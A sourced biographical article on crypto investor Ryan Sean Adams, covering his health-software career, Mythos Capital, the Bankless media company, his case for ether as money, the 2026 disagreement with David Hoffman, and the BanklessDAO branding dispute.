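# Ryan Sean Adams: from health-care software and crypto investing to co-founding and hosting Bankless

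## His career before Bankless, from biographies and company filings

Ryan Sean Adams is a crypto investor and a co-founder of Bankless, a media company that covers Ethereum and the financial services that run on it. He started Bankless as a newsletter in 2019 and has hosted its podcast with David Hoffman since March 2020. *Ryan Sean Adams*, a short profile on the crypto news site Blockworks, describes him as an "open finance maximalist" who wants to bring the first billion people into crypto. People outside crypto mostly know him from a February 2023 interview in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who had warned about advanced AI for some twenty years, told him and Hoffman that AI would probably destroy humanity. Before crypto, Adams spent about fourteen years in technology consulting and hospital software.

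### Terms

A blockchain is a ledger of transactions that many computers keep jointly, with no single owner. Bitcoin, the first blockchain, records payments in a currency of the same name. Ethereum is a public blockchain that also runs programs, and people use its currency, ether (ETH), to pay to use it and to secure it. Staking means locking up a currency to help run and secure its network in return for a reward.

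Decentralised finance, or DeFi, is lending, trading and saving through programs on a blockchain instead of through banks or brokers. Early Bankless texts also use the name "open finance". "Going bankless" is Adams's phrase for holding one's own crypto assets and using DeFi in place of a bank. "Ether as money" is short for the claim that ether is, or must become, a store of value and not only a way to pay network fees.

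A token is a tradable unit issued by a program on a blockchain, sometimes with voting rights. A decentralised autonomous organisation (DAO) is a group whose token holders vote on its decisions and spending. Bankless is a media company owned by its founders. BanklessDAO is a separate community of token holders that started under the Bankless name in 2021.

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue the aims its makers intend. A superintelligence is an AI that outperforms all of humanity at every intellectual task. AI existential risk is the possibility that advanced AI kills everyone or permanently ends human control of the future.

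### Three biographies that disagree

CryptoSlate, a crypto news site, has the fullest published profile of Adams's early career. IQ.wiki's *Ryan Sean Adams*, an entry in an online crypto encyclopedia, describes the same period but gives different job titles and one different date. CoinMarketCap, a site that tracks crypto prices, has a much grander account that names no companies.

| | CryptoSlate | IQ.wiki | CoinMarketCap |
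|---|---|---|---|
| Degree | Business administration, Brock University | BA with honours in business administration, Brock University | – |
| Vivus Software, 2003–2009 | Vice president and principal | Vice president and principal | – |
| Meddius | Led sales, marketing and operations until 2014 | Vice president of sales, no dates | – |
| Premier, Inc. | Products, engineering teams and market launches; no start date | Vice president for Integrated Platform & Analytics, from 2016 | – |
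| Companies led as CEO before crypto | – | – | Two, unnamed |
| Sale of a start-up | – | – | One, in health-care technology, unnamed |
| Reach of the software | – | – | One third of US hospitals |
| Mythos Capital | Launched 2017 | Founded November 2017 | Founder, no date |

The first two sources both describe Meddius, word for word, as a start-up focused on "improving patient care by helping organizations make healthcare information universally accessible". They probably draw on a single text, which Adams may well have written himself, so their agreement is weaker evidence than two independent accounts would be. Much of the CoinMarketCap entry matches the notes to Epicenter's *Mythos Capital*, a 2020 podcast interview with Adams, but the sentence about two CEO posts and a sale does not appear in those notes, and CoinMarketCap gives no source for it.

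### Vivus and Meddius

Adams graduated from Brock University in Ontario, but neither biography gives the year. He then worked at Vivus, which CryptoSlate describes as a technology consulting and "human capital management" company, meaning that it also dealt with hiring and managing staff. A principal in a consulting firm is usually a senior partner and often a part-owner, so he could have had a larger role than "vice president" suggests, though one still well below chief executive. The biographies are the only source for these six years.

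Meddius's history is easier to check because the company published announcements and a listed company eventually bought it. Hospitals keep patient records, billing and purchasing in separate computer systems, which often store the same facts in incompatible formats. Meddius, a private company in Charlottesville, Virginia, sold a device that passed data between these systems. According to a company press release (Meddius, 2008), the Integration Router was a single rack-mounted device that took in messages from one system, converted them between formats (including HL7, the common standard for clinical data, and X12, a standard for business transactions), and sent them to the system that needed them.

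That release announced a contract with Premier, a company that hospitals then owned and that negotiated purchases for them. Meddius was to feed hospitals' clinical data into SafetySurveillor, Premier's web-based system for detecting infections that patients pick up during treatment. Nearly 200 hospitals had chosen SafetySurveillor by then. Premier's technical head for the product said the Meddius device was quicker to install because it needed little or no change to a hospital's firewall. Premier was working with Meddius more than five years before it bought the company. If Adams stayed at Vivus until 2009, the contract also came before he joined Meddius.

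Two sources name Jeff Gunther as the head of Meddius, which bears on the claim that Adams was a CEO. The 2008 release quotes Gunther as president. *Getting Results* (McNair, 2010), a profile in a local paper, describes him as the founder and chief executive of both Meddius and a second technology firm, Intalgent. The article is about his decision to let his 22 employees set their own hours, and that headcount gives a fair idea of the scale of the business.

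So Adams was not chief executive of Meddius in May 2010. He could have succeeded Gunther in the next three and a half years, but the two biographies that name the company give him lesser titles, and a profile listing his achievements would be unlikely to omit the top job. He was probably a senior manager in charge of sales and, according to CryptoSlate, marketing and operations too. The two CEO posts therefore can't be matched to any company, since Vivus and Meddius are the only small firms in his pre-crypto career and no named source says he was chief executive of either.

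### The sale to Premier

Premier completed the purchase on 31 October 2013 for $8.1 million, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2014), a quarterly report filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Of that, $231,000 was for net tangible assets such as cash and equipment, and $2.2 million was for intangible assets, a class that includes technology, trade names and customer relationships. The other $5.7 million, about 70 percent of the price, was goodwill, the amount a buyer pays above the value of everything it can separately identify.

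Meddius was a small purchase for Premier, which had completed its stock-market flotation on 1 October, raising $874 million before costs. In July of the same year, Premier had paid $28.7 million for SYMMEDRx, which analysed hospital costs. In August 2014 it agreed to pay $48.5 million for Aperek, which made purchasing software.

According to the quarterly report, Premier bought Meddius mainly to collect real-time data for PremierConnect, the platform through which Premier offered its analysis to hospitals. In the results release attached to Premier's *Form 8-K* (2014), chief executive Susan DeVore said she expected the technology to be "integral to our core informatics products and services". On a call with analysts that August, reported by WRAL TechWire, she said other acquisitions had brought new customers or new products, but Meddius was "more of an internally strategically important acquisition"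 that gave Premier a "data acquisition engine".

The quarterly report's note on the purchase does not name the sellers or managers of Meddius, so the sale is documented but Adams's part in it is inferred. Meddius is almost certainly the start-up CoinMarketCap refers to, because it is the only one in his biographies known to have been bought. It is unclear whether "sold" means that he owned a share, helped to negotiate the deal or simply worked there at the time. The word more obviously applies to Gunther, who founded the company.

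The hospital figure is more plausible than the CEO posts, provided it refers to Premier. In 2008 Premier served 1,700 of the somewhat under 6,000 hospitals in the US, so a product supplied to its whole membership would have reached nearly a third of them. Meddius, by contrast, had only 22 staff, including Intalgent's, and SafetySurveillor had fewer than 200 hospitals signed up when Meddius began work on it. According to CryptoSlate's profile, Adams launched new products at Premier, which is consistent with the figure. However, no one has named the product, and not all hospitals that buy supplies through Premier use its software.

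### When he joined Premier

The accounts seem to differ on when Adams joined Premier. CryptoSlate places him at Meddius until 2014 and then at Premier, while IQ.wiki gives 2016 as the year he joined Premier. Premier's purchase of Meddius at the end of October 2013 partly reconciles these dates, since anyone still at Meddius in 2014 was already working for a Premier company. Adams may have moved from Meddius to a job at the parent company in 2014, then become vice president for Integrated Platform & Analytics in 2016.

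Adams's duties at Premier also suggest that he came over with its acquisition of Meddius. According to CryptoSlate, he managed engineering teams at Premier and led the market launch of "interoperability and platform offerings". Interoperability means getting separate systems to exchange data, which was Meddius's whole business and Premier's stated reason for buying it, so a manager from Meddius would be a natural fit for the job. He could still have left in 2014 and come back two years later, since no dated company document rules this out.

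### How he came to crypto

According to the notes for *Building Decentralized Finance*, a Mark Moss Show podcast on which he was a guest, Adams discovered Bitcoin in 2014 and decided to start Mythos Capital in 2017. If both dates are right, he had known about crypto for about three years before he made it his work, and he spent at least part of that time at Premier. By IQ.wiki's dates, he became a vice president there two years after discovering Bitcoin.

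His reasons for leaving health care are harder to establish. Adams has told the story himself at least twice. The notes to the 2020 interview list his "background as a tech entrepreneur and how he got involved in crypto" among the topics, along with the thesis behind Mythos and the importance of self-sovereignty, meaning control of one's own money without an institution in between. Real Vision (2023) published a conversation, recorded on 20 June, in which its co-founder Raoul Pal asked Adams and Hoffman about their "differing journeys into crypto". Bankless also advertised an interview by Pal as one where the hosts share their "origin stories". None of these notes recounts the stories or gives a motive for the change of career. Rising crypto prices may have drawn him in, since they climbed steeply in 2017 and many people with savings and a technical background made the same move, but this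 is a guess based only on the timing.

### Mythos Capital

IQ.wiki dates the founding of Mythos to November 2017. CryptoSlate's profile describes Mythos as "an investment company that holds cryptoassets and services crypto networks", and the notes to the 2020 interview describe it as "a crypto fund and staking provider for 'big fish' stakeholders". Going by these descriptions, Mythos bought and held crypto assets and also did staking work for people or firms with large holdings.

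Staking requires computers that stay online and follow the network's rules without error, and a large holder may prefer to pay someone else to run them. On many networks, the holder can assign coins to a provider without giving up ownership, and the provider keeps part of the reward as a fee. Ethereum did not open staking until December 2020, so any staking work Mythos did before then was on other networks.

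It is unclear whether Mythos also invested other people's money. "Fund" suggests that it did, since the word normally means a pool with outside investors, but "investment company that holds cryptoassets" could equally describe a firm that invested only its founder's capital. The mention of "big fish" does not help much, because a client who pays for staking is buying a service and may not have given anyone money to manage. None of the descriptions gives a sum under management or names an investor. An American fund that raises money privately from outsiders normally files a notice of the offering with the SEC, so a filing could settle the question.

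### Personal investments

Adams also invested in start-ups under his own name. DefiLlama, a site that tracks DeFi, lists him as an investor in seven funding rounds between September 2020 and February 2023. The earliest, on 23 September 2020, was a $2 million seed round (a first sale of shares or tokens to investors) for Dune Analytics, which makes tools for searching and charting Ethereum data. On 26 July 2021 he joined a $3.3 million seed round for Lyra Finance, which built a market for crypto options, and on 25 August 2021 he joined an $8 million round for Euler, a lending service run by software instead of a bank.

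These sums are for whole rounds, and Adams's own share is not listed. It may have been modest, since DefiLlama lists eighteen backers each for Dune and Euler, including large venture firms. The site also asks readers to submit missing rounds, so seven is better read as a minimum.

Adams made all seven investments after starting the Bankless newsletter, and Hoffman took part in five of them. By then Adams was writing for crypto users, some of whom were potential customers of the companies he backed. When the two hosts later announced Bankless Ventures, the investment fund they started in 2023, they said the network around Bankless had brought them more deals than "two individuals can handle", according to IQ.wiki.

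## What he wrote and argued: going bankless and ether as money

Adams was running Mythos Capital when he announced his newsletter, shortly before its first edition in the week of 2 September 2019. In his welcome post on Bankless, he promised three pieces a week: a rundown of money-making opportunities on Monday, a tactic to try on Tuesday and an essay on strategy on Thursday. Readers would get it free for about sixty days, then pay $12 a month from 1 November. Adams defended the price by noting that a good lending deal could earn someone an extra 5 percent. At that rate, a subscriber needed about $2,900 in crypto to recover the $144 yearly cost.

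In the post, Adams also said he would help readers decide which crypto money to hold and how to earn a return on it. He refused to pick the next "hot ICO" (an initial coin offering, the public sale of a new token), trade short-term price movements or look for a blockchain that might replace Ethereum. He described crypto as a revolution that would take decades and "not a get-rich-quick scheme", but told readers they could "front-run billions of future users", meaning buy before everyone else. He warned that they could lose what they put in if crypto failed badly, and compared the risk to holding shares in Bear Stearns, the investment bank that collapsed in 2008.

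He hoped to reach a billion users within a decade. "More users more value for all", he wrote. The mission was financial as well as social, because newcomers who buy ether push up its price for existing owners.

### Going bankless

The launch post counts borrowing as one way of going bankless, and it is the one that best shows how a program can do a bank's work. The example loan below uses round numbers and does not come from Adams's writing.

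Suppose someone owns 15 ether worth $200 each, or $3,000 in total, and wants $1,000 to spend without selling any. They send the ether to a lending program, which locks it up as collateral and gives them 1,000 tokens, each meant to be worth a dollar. The collateral must stay above 150 percent of the loan.

| Price of ether | Value of collateral | Collateral as a share of the loan |
|---|---|---|
| $200 | $3,000 | 300% |
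| $150 | $2,250 | 225% |
| $120 | $1,800 | 180% |
| $100 | $1,500 | 150%: the program sells |

The sale is triggered if ether falls by 50 percent, but the borrower can prevent it by adding collateral or repaying part of the debt. If they do neither, the program sells ether to cancel the $1,000 loan, usually takes a penalty, and returns what is left, at most $500. The borrower still has the 1,000 tokens. Apart from the penalty and interest, they are no poorer than someone who held 15 ether through the fall, but they no longer own most of that ether, so they would gain less if the price recovered.

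The program replaces the bank's safekeeping, credit check and debt collection. Borrowers don't have to give their name or income because the collateral is worth more than the debt. People whom banks turn away can therefore borrow, but only if they already have savings in ether.

The risks are different from a bank's. Nobody can reset a lost password to a crypto wallet, and no government insures the deposit. The dollar token may stop being worth a dollar. Prices can also move faster than a borrower can react. Ether lost more than 40 percent on 12 March 2020. The programs themselves can fail too. In April 2026 attackers took about $300 million in a hack involving KelpDAO and the lending service Aave. A summary of the Bankless podcast episode *$300M DeFi Hack Fallout* (2026) lists the weaknesses as misplaced trust in the bridges that carry assets between blockchains, poor risk settings and single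 points of failure. After the hack, Arbitrum, a network built on Ethereum, froze funds. This may have helped the victims, but it also showed that someone had the power to freeze them.

### The case for ether as money

A loan like this needs collateral, and Adams's argument for ether as money grew largely out of that need. He set it out in 2019 in his own newsletter and, at about the same time, in a guest essay for another newsletter, The Defiant. In *Ethereum Only Wins if ETH is Money*, he called ether a "triple-point asset". It is like a government bond because stakers earn income on it, like oil because people use it up when they pay for transactions, and like gold because people hold it to store wealth. He defined ether's "monetary premium" as any value beyond what the first two uses explain.

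That definition makes the premium hard to test. If a speculative bubble raises ether's price, the excess also counts as monetary premium, and the price alone can't show whether buyers want a store of value or hope to resell soon.

#### What secures the network

Adams began with security. Under staking, an attacker who wants to rewrite Ethereum's ledger needs to control a large amount of ether, so an attack costs more as the price rises. For example, 5 million ether costs $1 billion at $200 each and $50 billion at $10,000, even before the attacker's own buying drives the price up. This security matters most for assets that exist only on the blockchain, such as ether, because no issuer can cancel them if they are stolen, as it could with dollar tokens. Adams admitted that it is difficult to say how much security is enough. His argument therefore shows that a higher price makes the network safer,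 but not that the network needs ether to be worth trillions.

Bitcoin advocates object to ether as money on this point. Morris (2020), in *In Cryptocurrency, It's Bitcoiners vs. Everyone Else*, described the "maximalists" among them as wanting crypto development and investment to focus on bitcoin and regarding nearly every other coin as a drain on it. One common complaint is that ether could inflate like a government currency because Ethereum has no fixed supply limit, while Bitcoin's is 21 million coins. Adams replied that ether's issuance was 4.6 percent a year and had only ever fallen, and that staking would reduce it to around 1 percent, less than gold's. He also argued that scarcity in both systems depends on a social contract among the people who run the software. He considered Bitcoin's policy worse because every four years it halves the reward that pays for the network's security,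 whether or not the network can afford the cut.

Adams has been right about issuance so far. In *Productive Money*, Christopher (2026) put the supply at about 121 million ether in April 2026, hardly more than when Ethereum switched to staking in September 2022. The security debate is less settled. Adams and Hoffman aired it in *The PoW vs. PoS debate* (2022), in which the investment analyst Lyn Alden and the Ethereum researcher Justin Drake argued over whether mining or staking is the better basis for a global money. Mining makes new coins costly to produce, like a commodity, while staking rewards existing holders, more like shares in a company. Alden and Drake also disputed how each system would recover if an attacker gained a majority.

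#### Why the collateral should have no issuer

In *ETH the Reserve Asset*, a Bankless newsletter essay from autumn 2019, Adams compared ether with other assets that could serve as collateral for loans. A holder of USDC, a dollar token, has to trust a company and the courts. The holder of a token representing a building has to trust its issuer, and a government can seize the building. Even bitcoin has to be wrapped for use on Ethereum, which at the time meant relying on a custodian called BitGo or on a newer scheme that itself needed ether as collateral. Adams argued that ether was the only asset on Ethereum that settled there without relying on anyone. He added that a holder can always turn ether into a company's IOU by depositing it at an exchange, but can't turn the IOU into something that needs no trust.

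From this he concluded that the more ether is worth, the more lending it can support, an idea he called "economic bandwidth." His example was DAI, a dollar-pegged token that borrowers create by locking up ether, much as in the loan above. At the time, $316 million of ether backed $86 million of DAI, a ratio of about 367 percent. If ether had been worth fifty times less, the same amount of DAI would have tied up 70 percent of the supply. If it had been worth fifty times more, about $1.1 trillion, 30 percent of the supply could have backed more than $100 billion of DAI. At the ratio he started from, the last figure is nearer $90 billion, but his argument still holds. He and Hoffman gave the idea its own episode, Bankless' *Economic Bandwidth* (2020), on 15 March, three days after the crash.

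Adams argued in the Defiant essay that Bitcoin offers open money but a closed banking system, because people who want to borrow or earn interest with bitcoin have to go through companies. This was his answer to Bitcoin advocates who would say that the better money already exists and lenders should use it. He named BlockFi as one of those companies, and it went bankrupt in November 2022. The bankruptcy supports his worry about company risk, but not his claim that ether must be the replacement.

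Volatility is a harder objection to answer, since few people want to price everyday goods in something that can lose half its value. Adams conceded that ether itself is too volatile for many uses as money, but argued that DAI solves the problem because it holds steady against the dollar and is backed by ether, as banknotes were once backed by gold. He also acknowledged in the newsletter that such schemes tie up a lot of capital. Backing $86 million of tokens this way took $316 million, whereas a company that keeps a dollar in the bank for every token would need only $86 million.

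Ethereum's users mostly chose company-issued dollar tokens over ether as money. The Ethereum researcher Dankrad Feist (2025) dates the high point of ether as money to 2020 and 2021, when sellers of digital art priced their work in ether and the auction houses Christie's and Sotheby's began to show prices in it. Stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value, then displaced it. Feist uses the equation MV = PQ, in which M is the amount of money, V is how often each unit changes hands, and PQ is the value of everything people buy with it. If Ethereum's users spend $100 billion a year and each unit of money changes hands ten times, they need $10 billion of money. If half of the spending moves to dollar tokens, they need only $5 billion of ether, and total trade on Ethereum can keep growing without bringing that demand back.

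Adams had expected some of this. In 2019 he wrote that there would be demand for less trustless assets, "no question", and that he too doubted the average person would give up convenience for trustlessness. He argued that such assets would still sit on a neutral base, as private websites sit on the internet's shared protocols. At the time he considered company-issued dollars inferior to ether as collateral. By mid-2025 his emphasis had changed, and in *The ETH Bet Is Simple* he cited record stablecoin supply as evidence that institutions were building on Ethereum, and so as a reason to buy ether.

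#### Value beyond fees

If people hold ether for safety and as collateral, demand for it should exceed anything that transaction fees can justify. Adams accepted that this is circular. A reserve asset is valuable partly because it is already valuable, and a higher price makes it more useful, which can raise the price again. The same loop can also push the price down, although he said less about that. He foresaw ether becoming the reserve asset first of Ethereum, then of crypto and finally of the world economy. He thought the first stage could be worth trillions of dollars and the last tens of trillions, but allowed that ether might well never reach the last.

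Investors who value ether by its income reject this step. Jeff Dorman, the investment chief of the asset manager Arca, puts Ethereum's fundamental value at roughly $50 billion and calls the rest "hopium", according to Basis Desk's AI-generated news report *Arca CIO Jeff Dorman Challenges Buterin on ETH Store of Value* (2026). At that day's price of $1,910, all the ether in existence was worth about $230 billion, so on Dorman's figures income doesn't account for almost four-fifths of the price. Adams would call that remainder monetary premium, and the two could agree on the figures but disagree about whether the premium will last.

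Dorman was responding to Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, who had sided with Adams a few days earlier. Ethereum destroys part of the fees that users pay, and some investors had treated this like a company buying back its shares. Buterin said the case for valuing ether that way "never was as strong as it seemed", according to *Vitalik Buterin says ETH should be valued as a store of value* (Abrams, 2026). He reasoned that maximising fees would force Ethereum to behave like a large corporation. This helps Adams's argument but also makes it riskier, because without a focus on fee income, ether's value depends more on whether people want it as money.

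In April 2026 Adams and Hoffman interviewed Mike McGuiness of Etherealize, a firm that promotes Ethereum to Wall Street, about a report on ether as "productive money". According to Christopher, the report divided the combined monetary premium of gold and bitcoin, about $31 trillion, by the number of ether to get roughly $250,000 each, when ether traded at about $2,300. Christopher notes that this isn't a price target. The figure shows what ether would be worth if its premium matched those of gold and bitcoin combined, but doesn't measure how likely that is.

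In 2025, Adams bet that institutions would supply the demand for ether. He pointed to new companies buying ether for their treasuries and to a day when ether funds took in more than $717 million. Ether reached a record price that August but had fallen below $1,600 by early June 2026.

### The disagreement with Hoffman

Hoffman sold all his remaining ether in May 2026 and explained why in Bankless' *ETH Is Money Was Always a Longshot*. He wrote that ether could have become a global money only if Ethereum had stayed far ahead of its competitors, and that it hadn't. He argued that markets value blockchains like Ethereum by their fees. As evidence, he noted that ether, and later the currency of its rival Solana, did best when their networks' share of fee revenue was high or rising. This is a correlation, though, and a boom in crypto activity could have raised both fees and prices.

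His other point weakens the 2019 case more. Ethereum helps whatever people already use as money, mostly the dollar. Hoffman called Ethereum "a giver, not a taker" because it supplies its services at cost, and concluded that "ETH becomes money only if Ethereum wins a fight it architecturally declines to fight." He recalled that the investor Nic Carter had warned on Bankless in 2020 that stablecoins were probably parasitic on ether. Ethereum carried $3 billion of stablecoins then and $163 billion by May 2026.

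Adams answered on X in early June, "There is no strong Ethereum without an $ETH worth trillions," as quoted in MEXC's *Bankless Host Says Ethereum Fails Without $ETH Value* (2026). He compared being optimistic about Ethereum but not ether to being optimistic about America but not its economy. Hoffman replied that the analogy fails and that something specific has to carry value from the network to the currency. Adams said the mechanism had been clear for years: people have to use ether as a store of value, a medium of exchange or a unit of account.

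Adams holds that Ethereum fails if ether does not become a store of value, while Hoffman holds that it can succeed anyway. Hoffman described ether as money "to some degree", said he was very optimistic about the network, and said he sold because he saw better uses for the capital. He did not say that ether had failed. Some Bitcoin supporters drew a much broader conclusion. *The Quiet Funeral of the Native Token* (Cubellis, 2026), written by an executive at a Bitcoin company, treated the sale as an admission that discredited every coin other than bitcoin.

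Much of the dispute is about what counts as success. Adams wants a financial system that doesn't depend on companies or governments. According to Crowdfund Insider's *ETH Must Become Global Store of Value for Ethereum to Succeed*, he considers it an illusion that Ethereum can flourish while its currency stagnates. If success means a system that uses ether as its money, his claim is close to true by definition. Hoffman considers a network that carries tokenised dollars for the whole world a success, even if its own currency gains little.

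There is also the factual question of whether Ethereum can stay secure with a cheaper ether. At June's prices all ether was worth around $200 billion, well short of "trillions", and the network still carried $163 billion of stablecoins. That counts against the strongest version of Adams's claim. But his 2019 essay had already treated stablecoins as a separate case, because their issuers can cancel them after a theft. A system built on assets that nobody can cancel might need much more security, and Ethereum hasn't yet had to support one on the scale he has in mind.

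### In public debate

Adams has done much of his advocacy as a host, and his own position is harder to identify there than in his essays. In Bankless' *How Should ETH Be Valued?* (2025), for example, he moderated a debate between Ryan Berckmans and Jon Charbonneau on whether the market overvalued or undervalued ether.

The show's best-known debate was about regulation. In October 2022, two weeks before the crypto exchange FTX filed for bankruptcy, Bankless hosted FTX's chief executive, Sam Bankman-Fried, and Erik Voorhees, founder of the exchange ShapeShift. Bankman-Fried had proposed that anyone should be free to publish DeFi code, but that websites offering it to ordinary American investors might need a licence. Voorhees objected that this would bring back the gatekeepers crypto was meant to remove.

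Adams's writing puts him closer to Voorhees. His newsletter taught people to use DeFi, and most of them need a website to do so in practice, so a licensing rule would have applied to the tools he recommended. But he has supported some regulation, welcoming the GENIUS Act, an American law on stablecoins, in 2025 because he expected it to bring their supply into the trillions. The two positions are consistent if he accepts rules for companies that issue tokens and opposes them for open software, though he may not draw the line exactly there.

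He took a more active part in *Ethereum's quantum plan Before Q-Day with Justin Drake* (2025), an interview about the day when someone can use a quantum computer to work out a wallet's private key from its public one and take the coins. The transcript is dated July 2025, but the speakers refer to January 2025 as a year earlier, so they probably recorded it in 2026. Drake expected the danger to arrive gradually, with the most valuable wallets at risk first. Adams treated it as a single event, the day an attack succeeds and something breaks, and asked what would happen to Bitcoin if nothing had been done to prepare it by then.

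Drake estimated that about 35 percent of bitcoins are in exposed wallets and that owners have lost access to perhaps 10 percent of the total, so nobody can move those to safety. Adams argued that Bitcoin's users must either change the software to freeze the lost coins or leave them for whoever first builds a machine that can take them. Drake agreed but pointed out that users could make this choice before any attack. A freeze would protect the price but weaken property rights. The dilemma supports Adams's 2019 argument that bitcoin's scarcity depends on agreement among people as much as ether's does. Ethereum's signatures have the same weakness, and Drake's target for fixing it was 2029.

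Adams has also criticised Ethereum's institutions. In June 2026 the Ethereum Foundation, the non-profit that funds much of the network's development, cut 54 jobs, about a fifth of its staff. On that week's podcast, Adams blamed an "execution crisis" rather than the shortage of money that some people saw, according to Benzinga's *There's An Execution Crisis In Ethereum* (2026). "What's the point of funding incompetent shipping?" he asked, using the software industry's word for releasing finished work.

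## The Bankless company, from its own records and press reports

Adams started Bankless alone as a newsletter, several months before David Hoffman joined him in 2020 to make the podcast. Press reports often date the company to 2020 instead and name both men as founders.

### The partnership with Hoffman

In a 2021 interview with Leising, *Q&A With Bankless Co-Founder David Hoffman*, Hoffman described how he and Adams met. He had a psychology degree and had worked as a counsellor and a personal trainer. In 2017 he began mining ether to pay for physical therapy school, became curious about it, and took his first crypto job the next February. Before Bankless he was chief operating officer of a start-up that sold property as tokens. He also had a podcast, POV Crypto, on which he argued for Ethereum against a college friend who preferred Bitcoin.

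Hoffman and Adams read each other's articles, exchanged messages on Twitter and then talked for an hour on Zoom. Once the newsletter had gained some readers, Hoffman urged Adams to start a podcast too. Adams said he wasn't interested. On the third or fourth attempt, Hoffman offered to make it with him and to do the editing and publishing, so that Adams would only have to turn up. Adams accepted, and the first episode came out on 2 March 2020.

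Neither Adams nor Hoffman wanted to run a large company. Hoffman told Leising that they had agreed "neither of us are CEOs" and that they enjoyed Bankless as a "lifestyle business that has cash flows". They still kept the goal of a billion users. In a 2023 post on Bankless, Hoffman described the audience as people already in crypto and the "crypto curious".

Adams returned to the show in 2025 after about 90 days away, according to the notes for Bankless' *ROLLUP*. The American Bazaar (2026) reported that in May 2026 he announced he was going into "passive mode" and that Hoffman would lead the team and its content. Adams kept only the weekly news episode. He said he needed to "touch grass" (spend time offline) and expected Hoffman to take the show beyond Ethereum.

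### Size and income

Hoffman said in April 2023 that Bankless had a team of 20, and in January 2025 that it had 20 day-to-day contributors. Adams's May 2026 announcement also confirmed that the company had laid off "a portion" of the team. A critic on X said it was the majority and complained that a former employee had to break the news. Neither gave a number. The same critic said Bankless had released more than 1,100 episodes in six years, which is about three and a half a week.

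Those figures measure staff and output, not audience. Hoffman boasted about the company's reach in a January 2025 post on Bankless, saying that "billions in capital" listens every week. That claim is about how rich the listeners are, and a few large investors could make it true.

In that post, Hoffman also said that he and Adams had built a profitable business with eight-figure annual recurring revenue (at least $10 million) within a year and without outside investors. Companies often calculate annual recurring revenue by multiplying a recent month's revenue by twelve, so a good month during a crypto boom could produce a figure that the company never earned over a full year.

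Membership alone probably didn't bring in that much. In May 2021 BanklessDAO gave 35,000 of its tokens to each premium subscriber who qualified, from a pool of at most 300 million. The pool was big enough for about 8,600 people, who would have paid $1.2 million a year at the newsletter's original price of $12 a month. Some subscribers didn't qualify, but even twice 8,600 subscribers would have paid only $2.5 million a year. Sponsors probably supplied most of the rest.

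The notes to a 2023 Bankless episode list six sponsors: the exchange Kraken, the wallet maker MetaMask, the payroll firm Toku, the trading service Uniswap, and two networks built on Ethereum, Arbitrum and Mantle. Bankless also discloses in the notes that it may earn a commission when readers buy through its links. All six sponsors sell to the people Bankless teaches to use crypto, which is one source of the complaint that Bankless has a conflict of interest.

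Paid membership came to include software as well as articles. A membership offer on CoinGecko, a crypto price site, lists market reports, a premium podcast feed, a private chat server with the hosts and a tool that checks a wallet for airdrops, which are free distributions of tokens that eligible people often miss. Bankless had bought Earnifi, a company that had such a tool, in November 2022. Adams said Hoffman had found it on Twitter and used it to check all his Ethereum addresses for missed airdrops, according to Blockworks' *Bankless Is Now More Than a Media Company*. Earnifi's founder, Dawson Botsford, became Bankless's first chief technology officer.

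By 2025 the company was also selling membership as a way to support its coverage. In *Bankless Is Changing*, Hoffman offered members early, ad-free Ethereum episodes and asked people to join to "signal that Ethereum content matters". He had just moved the AI programmes to a separate feed.

### The move off Substack

Bankless moved from Substack, a newsletter platform, to its own website on Friday 10 March 2023. The date comes from a help page, Bankless (2023), and Blockworks' *Bankless Enhances Web3 Push With New 2.0 Launch* also puts the launch on a Friday. Adams told Blockworks that the company wanted "more control over our future" and to "double down on Web3", a loose name for internet services built on blockchains.

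The new site let members pay in crypto and claim digital collectibles with one click. Previously, staff had emailed the links by hand. Some collectibles recorded that a member had attended an event or listened to an episode. Adams expected them to become standard for creators as different as Lex Fridman and Taylor Swift. Blockworks gives no sales figures for the collectibles, which look more like a reward for loyal members than a large source of income.

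After the move, Bankless ran its own accounts and membership pages, so it could add features that Substack didn't offer. It still relied on other companies, sending its newsletters through Ghost, another publishing service, and taking crypto payments through Coinbase.

### BanklessDAO

The founders' reluctance to manage people led to BanklessDAO. Hoffman told Leising that listeners kept offering to work for free, but he and Adams did not want to build a company large enough to use their help. A DAO could grow to the size of a corporation without either of them having to run it.

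They launched the DAO on 4 May 2021 with a token called BANK, capped at 1 billion. Collective Shift's *Bankless DAO* lists 30 percent for past supporters and the rest for the DAO's treasury. To get their 35,000 BANK, exactly the amount needed to join the DAO as a full member, subscribers had to hold a badge, a digital collectible showing they had paid for membership. The launch post on Bankless proposed a later distribution for people who were already premium members at 7am UTC on launch day, so no one could buy a subscription just to get the tokens.

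The founders gave BANK away instead of selling it. Hoffman argued that a token helps a community focus on shared goals and that selling it would weaken that focus. Leising suggested in the interview that giving it away also avoided some of the legal risk of raising money from the public. But the giveaway left the DAO with little cash. In March 2023 its treasury held about $1.4 million, mostly in BANK and ether, according to Blockworks. BANK's total market value had fallen from $15.6 million in April 2022 to $4.6 million. When a DAO sells its own token to pay its bills, it pushes the price down further.

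Bankless LLC and BanklessDAO shared a name but not an owner. BanklessDAO's *Media and Social DAO* describes the founders as having "stepped back" after the DAO's launch and the company as its own "media node", one of several outlets in a wider movement.

#### The Arbitrum grant

This arrangement broke down in November 2023, when BanklessDAO asked Arbitrum for a grant of 1.82 million ARB, Arbitrum's token, to make educational content. IQ.wiki's *Bankless* records objections that the proposal didn't explain in detail how the DAO would spend the money, and that the DAO was benefiting from a brand it hadn't built. Arbitrum had sponsored the Bankless podcast earlier that year, so outsiders had good reason to assume that the Bankless company and the DAO were the same organisation.

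BanklessDAO replied that the company had nothing to do with the request. The DAO said it had more than 200 active contributors and relied on donations and grants, according to Coinlive. Adams said that he and Hoffman had never sold any BANK, voted in the DAO or benefited from it financially, CryptoRank reported. His statement is plausible regarding direct payments, but the company may have gained indirectly, since the airdrop rewarded its paying customers and the DAO's volunteers spread its name.

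Critics weren't satisfied. A crypto firm's chief executive, who goes by Foobar, accused the founders of "legitimacy grifting" for claiming that the two groups were unrelated. On 26 November the founders announced they would ask the DAO to vote on separating the brands and would then "burn" (permanently destroy) all their BANK. They said sharing the name was "too confusing for the industry to accept".

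DAO members describe the separation as their own decision. Black Flag DAO's *Our Purpose* (2024) says that the founders had imagined a brand with no one in charge and that the experiment reached a "natural conclusion" when the community picked another name and purpose. The DAO's *Community Review* likewise says that the community chose to end the association in 2024.

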